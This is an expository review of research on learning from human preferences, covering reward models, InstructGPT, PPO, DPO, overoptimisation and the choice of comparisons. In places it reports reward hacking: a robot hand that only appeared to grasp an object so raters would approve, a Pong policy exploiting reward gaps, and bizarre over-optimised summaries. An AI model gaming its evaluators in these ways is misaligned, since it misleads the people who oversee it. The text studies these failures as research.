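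OpenAI also reported that one robot, which was supposed to grasp an object, instead put its hand between the object and the camera. Raters approved because the hand looked as if it was grasping the object. The team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture so that raters could judge depth.

### Removing one part at a time

Christiano and colleagues removed or changed parts of the method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. For these tests, they used 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game.

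The clearest result was that collecting comparisons throughout training worked better than collecting them all at the start. When they were all collected at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward, and the policy exploited the gaps in strange ways. In Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. These offline Atari runs used 5,000 labels where the others used 5,500, but that small difference is unlikely to explain the behaviour. Kaufmann and colleagues report that later studies have confirmed the value of updating the reward model during training.

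The result for query selection was less encouraging. The system trained three reward models, each on a different random sample of the answers, and averaged their predictions. To choose its questions, it drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and picked those for which the three predictions differed most. Suppose the models give clip A a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 chance of winning. The average is 0.5, but the predictions are far apart, so an answer should help. If all three predictions are 0.5, the clips are probably about equally good and the answer will be close to a coin toss. The spread of the predictions is a rough measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty that more labels would reduce.

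On some tasks, choosing questions by how much the models disagreed gave worse results than choosing them at random. The researchers called this measure crude and said a better one would estimate how much each answer would help the learner. Disagreement doesn't account for whether the policy will repeat the behavior in the clips. Tests with synthetic labels also can't show whether people would struggle to judge the chosen pairs. Later researchers have tried more refined selection rules, including on language models.

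The team also tried scores instead of comparisons, training the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip. Comparisons worked much better for the robots, probably because the rewards there varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict. In the Atari games, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than plus or minus, neither method was consistently better. The test favored scores, because the program's scores were perfectly accurate. The researchers had chosen comparisons mainly because they found it much easier for people to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

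Another test, on the robot tasks only, replaced clips with single frames. Matching the original results with single frames would have taken many more comparisons. Longer clips provided more information per comparison but less per frame. Raters needed some time to understand even a short clip, while for longer clips, rating time grew in proportion to length. The researchers chose the shortest clip length at which rating time grew in this way.

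They also plotted results for a single reward model instead of three, and for training without a penalty on large network weights, but drew no conclusions from either.

### Do raters add up rewards?

The method assumes that raters judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues, who include the two designers of TAMER, argued in 2022 that this assumption is wrong. Suppose that, in the task where each step gives a reward of −1, one clip shows a vehicle taking two steps towards its goal and another shows it taking two steps away. Both sums are −2, so the formula predicts that raters will split evenly, yet most people would surely prefer the first clip.

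In another example, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends just before the crash. The other shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher sum of rewards because the scrape carries a penalty and the crash into the wall hasn't happened yet.

They proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far each action falls short of the best one available. For action a in state s:

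regret = V\*(s) − Q\*(s,a)

This is COACH's advantage with the sign reversed. The asterisks mark values calculated for the best possible policy, not the learner's current one. A clip's regret is the sum of the regrets of its steps.

The two steps towards the goal have a regret of 0, while the two steps away have a regret of 4, because the vehicle has used two steps and needs two more to get back to where it started. Replacing the summed reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with the negative of the regret raises the chance of preferring the first clip from 50% to about 98%.

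### Evidence from a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two assumptions on Amazon Mechanical Turk with a game in which a van crosses a grid of roads. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep cost $50, and each move cost $1 or $2 depending on the surface. Coins and roadblocks changed the total slightly. Participants learned these amounts, practised driving, and then each compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people.

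| Assumption about how people judge clips | Average loss in predicting their answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.69 |
| By summed reward | 0.62 |
| By regret | 0.57 |

Regret predicted the answers better, but neither assumption predicted them well. For a single choice between two clips, a loss of 0.62 corresponds to a probability of about 54% for the clip the rater chose, and a loss of 0.57 to about 57%.

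The researchers also tested this more directly by looking at pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward. People's preferences still correlated with where the van started and ended up, with a correlation of about 0.3.

The researchers also learned rewards from the answers and used those rewards to train policies. With roughly 20 to 90 answers, the regret assumption led to a near-optimal policy more often than the summed-reward assumption did. With about 180 or more answers, both always led to one, but this depended on extra data that the team had collected specifically to help the summed-reward method. Without that data, the summed-reward method produced policies worse than moving at random.

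Regret also has a theoretical advantage. Adding 2 to every step in the goal task changes which actions are best, so it changes the regrets and therefore the predicted answers. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always contain enough information to find the best policies.

But this was a small game with predictable moves, and its players knew the exact value of everything. The contractors in 2017 had only a short description of each task. They were also told "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which would have pushed them towards judging by summed reward. Even so, the Enduro raters who favoured progress towards overtaking seem to have considered what was likely to happen after the clip ended.

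### Replies to the objection

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation of why the 2017 method works even if people judge by regret. The reward model then learns advantages under the best policy, and a policy that treats them as rewards can still learn the right behaviour. The best action in any state has an advantage of 0, and every other action has a negative advantage. The highest possible return is therefore 0, and the only way to get it is to take the best action every time.

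Such a reward is also easy to learn from, because the learner finds out at once whether each action was right. But it has to be accurate. In the four-square task from the dog example, with a reward of −1 per step, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has −2. If the learned values are all 1.5 too high, they become 1.5 and −0.5. Stepping forward and back then gives a total reward of 1 each time, so the dog keeps doing it and never goes to the goal. Comparisons of equally long clips can't correct this error, because it adds the same amount to every step.

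Others doubt that raters can judge regret, since they may not know the best policy. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) suggests that people add up the rewards in the clip and then estimate how well the policy they are watching would do from there. This would explain why raters prefer a robot that is approaching its goal, and they would only have to guess about the near future. Regret is also awkward to compute, because the best policy changes every time the learned reward does.

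Hejna and colleagues avoided that difficulty in *Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023). They accepted regret as the better account and replaced the advantage in the formula with the logarithm of the policy's probability for each action. The comparisons then train the policy directly, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning.

Researchers can also change how raters judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, found that people's judgments moved closer to either assumption when they saw the relevant totals beside the clips or were trained to use them. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some cases. Training didn't always carry over to a new task, possibly because applying it was tiring. Showing the totals is impractical outside a laboratory because it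 requires already knowing the reward.

Another option is to compare complete runs. When moves have predictable results and both runs start in the same place and continue to the end, regret and summed reward rank the runs the same way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole runs to simulate raters for this reason, though this makes it harder to tell which part of a run led to the preference.

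The disagreement matters most for tasks with many steps. Chatbot developers usually ask raters to compare complete answers, and the developers treat each answer as a single action. The standard training method then follows from either assumption.

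## InstructGPT: human feedback applied to language models

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could continue almost any text but often failed to do what its user asked. It had learned to predict the next word on web pages, where a request isn't always followed by an answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced three more story prompts, while InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback, wrote the story.

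The training had three stages. The model first learned to imitate answers written by people. A reward model then learned from people's rankings of the model's answers. Finally, reinforcement learning trained the model to produce answers that the reward model scored higher. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this sequence as the standard one for language models.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

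OpenAI had already tried the method on a narrower task. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (words or parts of words). The models first imitated summaries that people had written of their own posts. Raters then compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices with the same Bradley–Terry loss as in the video-clip experiment.

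In 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues had collected such comparisons online, while the model was training. Their raters favoured summaries that copied sentences from the original, but the researchers thought these summaries were poor. Stiennon's team therefore sent raters large batches of comparisons, checked the answers and retrained the models between batches. They called this offline collection, although later batches included summaries from newer policies.

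The researchers hired raters through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, paid them by the hour, and kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough during paid training. Before reading a post, raters wrote down what they thought each summary meant, which revealed ambiguities they might have missed if they had read the post first.

On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Random answers would agree 50% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the difficulty of the comparisons. On another set, taking the most common answer from three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The team still usually paid for only one answer per pair so that it could cover more pairs.

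The final dataset had 64,832 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to human-written ones 61% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate people, 43% of the time. Some of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. Correcting for length lowered raters' preference for the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter policy by roughly five percentage points, to about 65%.

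### From demonstrations to a trained policy

Ouyang's team extended the method from summaries to almost any request. Most of their prompts came from customers trying out early InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website. Nearly half were requests to write something, such as a story, and others were requests for facts, ideas or a rewrite.

| Stage | Training prompts | Written by raters | Sent by customers | What raters did with each prompt |
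|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | Wrote a good answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | Ranked 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. These comparisons overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted, fitting its training data too closely and doing worse on new data. Processing all the comparisons for a prompt together solved the problem and saved computing time.

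To make the reward model, the researchers took a language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. Larger reward models took a lot of compute to run and were less stable in training.

In the last stage, the policy generated about 256,000 answers, and the reward model scored them without raters. For the largest policy, this stage took less than 2% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-3.

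### How OpenAI chose its raters

About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI, wrote the demonstrations and ranked the answers. OpenAI gave applicants a test with four parts:

- flagging text that might upset people, such as violent or political material
- ranking answers by quality
- writing answers to delicate prompts
- stating which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about.

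The researchers had done the first two tasks themselves and looked for about 75% agreement with their own judgements, and for an average mark of about 6 out of 7 on the written answers. They were therefore choosing people who already tended to agree with them. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT follows the preferences of its raters and of the researchers who instructed them, not human values in general. Of the 19 raters who answered a survey, about three-quarters were under 35, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi.

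These raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group from the same companies, who took no test and supplied no training data, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. High agreement doesn't prove the answers are right, because two raters can miss the same mistake.

The researchers tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of the raters who trained it. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of new raters with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they had learned from. They therefore generalized well to new raters, at least to those OpenAI had recruited in the same way.

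### Results against GPT-3

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The second group of raters had similar preferences, as did the first group on prompts that customers had originally sent to GPT-3.

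InstructGPT also invented facts less often than GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should use only the text supplied, it added unsupported information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but not without that instruction. It did no better on tests of social bias.

Some faults probably came from the feedback. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately and listed several possibilities. The researchers had told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general. The researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final tests, but during training they had told raters to put helpfulness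 first. As a result, InstructGPT usually obeyed harmful instructions.

### How text differs from robots and games

In each episode of InstructGPT's reinforcement learning, the system picked a prompt at random, the policy wrote an answer, and the reward model scored it. The episode then ended, and the answer did not affect which prompt came next. Researchers call this kind of problem a contextual bandit, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. It differs from controlling a robot, where each movement changes what the robot will see and can do next.

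Developers can treat a whole answer as one action, even though the policy writes it one token at a time. Adding a constant to every reward is then harmless, unlike in tasks where the learner can end a run early. But a single score for a long answer doesn't show which sentence was at fault.

People are also further removed from the learner in InstructGPT than in TAMER or the 2017 experiment. TAMER's trainers reacted within about a second, and the raters in the 2017 experiment judged clips while the policy was training. InstructGPT's raters ranked batches of answers, most of them from models that had only imitated demonstrations and a few from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the policy's answers became less like the ones the raters had seen.

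### Reward minus a penalty for change

Both OpenAI teams limited this drift with a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model. The reference was the model as it stood after learning from demonstrations. The policy π should maximise:

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a prompt x, it is the average of ln(π(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) over the answers y that the policy gives. It is 0 when the two models give every answer the same probability, and positive otherwise. A larger β increases the penalty for moving away from π_ref. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to stop the policy from settling on a single kind of answer and to keep it close to the answers that the reward model learned from.

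The best policy under this objective has an exact formula:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(x)

Here r(x,y) is the reward, and Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) ÷ β) over all possible answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this policy is the best, take logarithms and rearrange:

r(x,y) = β × ln(π\*(y|x) ÷ π_ref(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

Putting this expression for r into the objective and cancelling the π_ref terms leaves:

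β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π\*)

The policy can't affect the first term. The second is a loss that disappears only when π equals π\*.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives the first with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, exp(1 ÷ 0.5) is about 7.39, so the second answer's weight rises from 0.2 to 1.48 while the first stays at 0.8. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. This policy scores 0.41 on the objective. Keeping the reference probabilities would score 0.2, and always giving the second answer would score slightly less than 0.2, because the penalty would cancel most of the reward. If β is 0.1, exp(1 ÷ 0.1) is about 22,000, and the second answer has a probability of over 99.9%.

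Now suppose that the reward model is wrong, and the second answer is a fluent falsehood that deserves −1. The true average reward is −0.2 under the reference model. Because the formula treats mistaken rewards the same as correct ones, the true average falls to −0.65 with β at 0.5 and to almost −1 with β at 0.1, while the average score from the reward model keeps rising.

Rare answers can be especially dangerous. If the reference model gives an answer once in a thousand times, raters will probably never see it. If the reward model wrongly scores that answer 3 and every other answer 0, the best policy with β = 0.5 gives it 29% of the time.

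InstructGPT used a β of 0.02, and the main summary models used 0.05. These numbers mean little without the scale of the rewards, because doubling both the rewards and β leaves the best policy unchanged. The KL divergence at the end of training is more informative, and was about 14 for the larger summary policy. Over a 48-token summary, a divergence of 14 means that each token the policy wrote was typically about a third more likely than under the reference model.

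Even with the penalty, reinforcement learning made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including answering questions about a passage. Raising β reduced the reward and never fully restored the lost performance. Mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the last stage worked better.

### How PPO pursues the objective

The formula for the best policy cannot be used to generate text directly, because Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and a language model has far too many to add up. OpenAI instead used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method from the same family as COACH.

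In each round of InstructGPT's training, the policy answered 512 prompts. The reward model scored the finished answers, and the program subtracted the KL penalty at each token. Another network, the value function, estimated how well each unfinished answer was likely to do. This is the critic's role, which COACH gave to a human trainer. The program compared the network's estimates with the actual results to calculate an estimated advantage, Â, for each token.

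PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It has to do this cautiously, because the estimates describe answers from the policy as it was before the update. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The quantity that PPO maximises, as *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) sets it out, is the average over tokens of:

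the smaller of ρ × Â and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × Â

The clip function replaces any ρ outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. InstructGPT used an ε of 0.2. If a token's advantage is 2, raising ρ from 1 to 1.2 increases the quantity from 2 to 2.4. Raising ρ to 1.5 leaves the quantity at 2.4, so maximizing it does not require raising ρ beyond 1.2.

Taking the smaller value matters when an update has moved a probability in the wrong direction. Suppose the advantage is −2 but ρ has risen to 1.5. The clipped value is −2.4 and the unclipped value is −3, so PPO uses −3, and the gradient still pushes the probability back down. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced the method, calls the result a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective.

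Clipping limits how far the policy moves in one round, but many small moves in the same direction can still add up to a large change. The KL penalty measures the policy's total distance from the reference model.

### DPO: training the policy directly on comparisons

PPO is complicated to run because the developer has to train a reward model first, then run several large networks together while the policy generates text. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

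Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the rearranged formula above, which gives the reward in terms of the best policy. The formula contains Z(x), which nobody can calculate, but the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both contain the same β × ln Z(x), so it cancels. If a rater preferred answer w to answer l, the difference is:

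D = β × ln(π(w|x) ÷ π_ref(w|x)) − β × ln(π(l|x) ÷ π_ref(l|x))

D replaces the difference between the two rewards in the Bradley–Terry loss, and training adjusts the policy to reduce that loss over all the comparisons.

This works in the two-answer example. With β at 0.5, the best policy gave the answers probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65, while the reference model gave them 0.8 and 0.2. The second answer contributes 0.5 × ln(0.65 ÷ 0.2), or 0.59, and the first contributes 0.5 × ln(0.35 ÷ 0.8), or −0.41. The difference is 1, the same as the gap between the two original rewards, so the policy can serve as a reward model when its probabilities are compared with the reference model's.

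At the start of training, the policy is the same as the reference model, so D is 0 for every pair and the predicted chance of each choice is 50%. Each update makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Pairs that the policy ranks wrongly get more weight, 0.73 when D is −1 compared with 0.27 when D is 1. When Rafailov and colleagues tried a simple version without these weights, the model could degenerate and produce bad text.

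On Reddit summaries, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. People who compared the two methods chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. These tests used models with at most 6 billion parameters. The comparison on dialogue was weaker, because the publicly available PPO model the researchers tried was no better than an untrained one. They had to use another method as a stand-in for good PPO.

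DPO also further reduces interaction with people. In its basic form, it learns from a fixed set of comparisons and never generates an answer during training. With PPO, the reward model can at least score new answers to prompts that no rater has seen, though its scores may be wrong.

### Overoptimisation

Stiennon's team found early on that optimizing a policy too far against a flawed reward model can make its output worse. They trained a series of policies against one of their earlier reward models, with weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the penalties weakened, the summaries improved at first and then got worse. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with raters' preferences.

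The summaries from the most extreme policy still gave the rough subject of each post, but in a bizarre style. Most of the published examples accused somebody of acting "stubbornly", had three question marks in the middle, and ended with a plea such as "pls halp". No rater would have wanted such summaries, but the reward model had learned from ordinary ones, so its scores for text this strange were meaningless.

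This is overoptimisation, which means raising the reward model's score so far that the quality it was meant to measure falls. Plotting the full curve with human raters would take an enormous number of comparisons, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of people. They took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised policies against each proxy and scored the policies' answers with the gold model.

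They tried two ways of optimising. One was PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's own score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

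best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The numbers a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a describes the early improvement and b describes how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it with n up to 60,000.

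An example with invented values shows the effect of b in reinforcement learning. If a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, when the KL divergence is about 20, then falls to 0.79 at a divergence of 100 and to 0 at about 148. If b is 0.3 instead, the score peaks at 3.09, at a divergence of about 106. In the experiments, larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed under reinforcement learning, so the gold score peaked higher and at a higher divergence.

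More data also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. The researchers tested only two policy sizes. The larger policy gained less from the training, probably because it started out better, but it peaked at almost the same divergence as the smaller one.

Most surprisingly, the gold score at any given divergence was the same with or without the KL penalty. The penalty only kept the policy from moving as far from its starting point, much as ending the training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings, but it fits the two-answer example, in which the penalty limited the damage from a wrong score without correcting the score.

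They consider two explanations for the fall, the first of which is noise. If a proxy's score is the true quality plus a random error that varies just as much, an answer that scores 2 points above average will be only 1 point better on average. Progress is then slower than it looks, but under these assumptions the true quality still rises with the score. The second explanation, which can account for a decline, is that the proxy is scoring answers unlike those in its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the dataset, the proxy may learn to reward length and keep doing so when answers are far too long. Stiennon's reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When raters improved a summary by making it shorter, the larger reward model scored the shorter version higher less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

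The gold model made these measurements possible, but it also limits them. The gold model and the proxies were all versions of GPT-3, so they may share errors that people wouldn't make. The experiment also treats the labels as correct by definition, which leaves out cases where raters themselves approve of a bad answer, as with the robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

### Fixed datasets and fresh judgements

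If reward models fail on unfamiliar answers, collecting judgements on the policy's latest answers should help. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate by how much. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Each round adds (d ÷ k) × (a − b × ln(d ÷ k)) to the gold score, and the total over k rounds exceeds the score from a single round by:

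b × d × ln k

With the invented values above, a policy that stops at a divergence of 20 would score 3.03 after two rounds instead of 1.79 after one. This calculated result assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and the calculation must fail if the rounds become too short. It agrees with the 2017 experiment, in which collecting comparisons throughout training worked better.

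DPO can also be overoptimized, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. As the policies moved away from the reference model, their answers again improved and then got worse, and the curve from the 2022 reinforcement learning experiments fitted the results well. The smaller models in particular relied on simple features such as length. Adding a correction for length to the training objective didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

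Overoptimisation remains hard to predict from the size of a dataset. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) tries to quantify how much overoptimisation limits the performance a policy can reach, and still treats the experiments of Gao and colleagues as the closest empirical precedent. Those experiments produced a clear rule for the size of the reward model but no equally clear one for the number of comparisons, which developers have to buy from raters.

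## ActiveUltraFeedback: choosing which comparisons to ask for

A developer who pays for every comparison can try to buy fewer by choosing them well. Many preference datasets are built by pairing answers at random or by a fixed rule, which spends part of the budget on comparisons that teach the model little. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) instead used active learning to pick one pair of answers for each prompt. They compared nine ways of picking the pair, and the best ones matched or beat earlier methods with as little as a sixth of the data.

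However, a language model supplied the labels in that study, and other researchers have found carefully chosen comparisons no better than random ones.

### From thirty answers to one comparison

The system takes prompts in batches of 64 and puts each batch through five steps:

1. Thirty language models, with between 0.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, answer each prompt.
2. A reward model estimates a score for every answer and how uncertain that score is.
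3. A selection method uses these estimates to pick two answers.
4. A judge decides which of the two is better.
5. The reward model trains on the labels collected so far.

As in the 2017 video-clip experiment, several reward models score each answer, and the spread of their scores measures the uncertainty. To save computation, the models are small networks that all use the output of one large network whose parameters stay fixed.

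Two extra terms in the training loss keep the spread meaningful. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, so two networks could agree about every pair and still give scores 5 points apart. One term prevents this by pulling scores towards zero. The other keeps each network near its own random starting point, so the networks don't all converge on the same solution.

Qwen 3 235B, a large language model, judged the answers, with no human raters. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average counted as the preferred one. On a benchmark that includes human judgements, its judgements matched people's 62.7% of the time.

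### Which answer would settle a disagreement?

Suppose three reward models estimate the chance that a rater will prefer the first answer in a pair. All three estimate 0.5 for pair A, but for pair B they estimate 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. An acquisition function chooses which pair to have labeled.

One option is to measure how unpredictable the rater's choice is, using entropy:

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

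Entropy is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.47 bits when p is 0.1 or 0.9. Averaged over the three models, it is 1 bit for pair A and 0.65 bits for pair B, so selecting the pair with the highest average entropy gives A. But all three models already agree that p is 0.5 for A, so they would learn nothing from a label.

Information gain corrects this by subtracting the average entropy from the entropy of the average prediction:

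information gain = H(average p) − average of H(p)

The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The information gain is therefore 1 − 1 = 0 bits for pair A and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 bits for pair B. If each of the three models starts with a credibility of one third and the rater prefers the first answer in B, their credibilities become about 7%, 33% and 60%. The same label for A would leave all three at one third.

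Ensemble disagreement, the rule from 2017, measures how far apart the predictions are. It also picks B, but it doesn't account for how strong the evidence would be. Predictions of 0.01 and 0.21 are as far apart as 0.4 and 0.6, but the first pair gives about three times as much information gain, because the rater making the unlikely choice would be strong evidence against the model that gave it a 1% chance.

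Volume removal, which Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues introduced for robots in 2017, is designed to choose a question that will rule out many possible reward functions whatever the rater answers. For each possible choice, it averages the probability that the models gave to the opposite choice, and the smaller of the two averages is the pair's value. A and B both get 0.5, so volume removal ranks them equally. A comparison of a clip with itself also gets 0.5, the highest possible value, a flaw that Erdem Bıyık and colleagues pointed out in work on information gain for robots.

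### Dueling bandits

Melikidze and colleagues took three of their nine methods from research on dueling bandits. In a bandit problem, a gambler looks for the best of several slot machines without wasting too many plays on bad ones. In the dueling version, she plays two machines at a time and learns only which did better. The thirty answers to a prompt correspond to the machines.

Suppose there are just four answers, with these estimated scores:

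| Answer | Estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| K | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| L | 2.8 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| M | 1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 |
| N | 0.0 | −0.6 to 0.6 |

InfoMax picks the pair whose outcome is least certain given these ranges. Under the Bradley–Terry model, M's chance of beating N could be from 25% to 96%, while K's chance of beating L is between 43% and 67%. InfoMax therefore compares M with N, even though both are poor answers.

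Double Thompson sampling draws a random score for each answer from its plausible range and picks the answer with the highest score. It then draws again until a different answer scores highest. M's best possible score is 2.5, which is too low to ever beat K, so the method compares K with L. MaxMinLCB also pairs K with L. It picks the answer with the highest worst-case chance of winning and pairs it with the rival against which that chance is lowest.

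The researchers added two methods based on the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good the better one is. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring answer from one random draw and the lowest-scoring from another, which here usually means K and N. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap that the ranges allow, which is also K and N, at 3.2 − (−0.6) = 3.8.

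### Nine methods compared

The researchers ran each method on about 60,000 prompts from the existing UltraFeedback dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the resulting pairs with DPO, then tested it on mathematics problems (GSM8K), following precise instructions (IFEval), truthfulness (TruthfulQA) and general quality as judged by another model (AlpacaEval 2). They also trained a separate reward model on the pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2. The starting scores were an average of 0.506 across the first four tests and 0.290 on RewardBench 2.

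| Method | How it picks two answers | Judge's average scores for the preferred and rejected answers | Gain on the four tests | Gain of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 4.5 and 3.6 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers, plus one of the other three | 4.7 and 3.8 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all thirty, after judging every one | 4.9 and 1.6 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
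| DeltaQwen | Always prefers a large Qwen model's answer to a tiny one's, with no judge | 4.5 and 2.9 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| InfoMax | Least certain outcome | 3.7 and 3.2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two likely winners | 4.9 and 4.6 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | Safest answer and its closest rival | 4.9 and 4.7 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| DRTS | Likely best and likely worst | 4.8 and 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
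| DeltaUCB | Largest possible gap | 4.7 and 2.1 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

All three dueling-bandit methods did worse than random selection on the four tests. Double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB found excellent answers, as their designers intended, but paired them with answers almost as good, so DPO had little contrast to learn from. InfoMax mostly picked answers from small, old models, whose erratic quality made them hard to predict.

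With DRTS or DeltaUCB, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons produced a better policy than 60,000 chosen at random, by UltraFeedback's rule, or by the dueling-bandit methods, which is where the one-sixth figure comes from. The reduction was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full original dataset. The two methods also did well with three other collections of prompts and with two alternatives to DPO.

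AlpacaEval 2 accounts for much of the average gain, but DRTS still gained more than twice as much as random selection on the other three tests (0.083 against 0.036). The advantage over random selection is less certain for reward models. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the reward model's average gain was 0.277 with DRTS and 0.282 with DeltaUCB. Random selection gained 0.278 in the main comparison, although the settings may not have been identical.

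The figure also leaves out some of the data and computation used. The large network inside the selecting reward model came from an existing reward model, so it had already learned from other people's preference data. Thirty models had to answer every prompt. For convenience, the researchers also had the judge score all the answers in advance, so the experiment itself saved no judging. DeltaQwen, which needs no labels, produced the best policy with DPO, though it was poor for training reward models and did much worse with the alternatives to DPO.

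### How many labels are necessary?

Statisticians have studied a similar question for decades under the name of experimental design. Their methods apply most directly when the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. What a comparison reveals about the weights then depends on z, the vector of differences between the two answers' features, and p, the predicted probability that the first answer is preferred. The learner sums p(1 − p) × zzᵀ over its comparisons to get an information matrix. In D-optimal design, the learner picks the comparison that would most increase the determinant of this matrix, which shrinks the region where the true weights are likely to lie.

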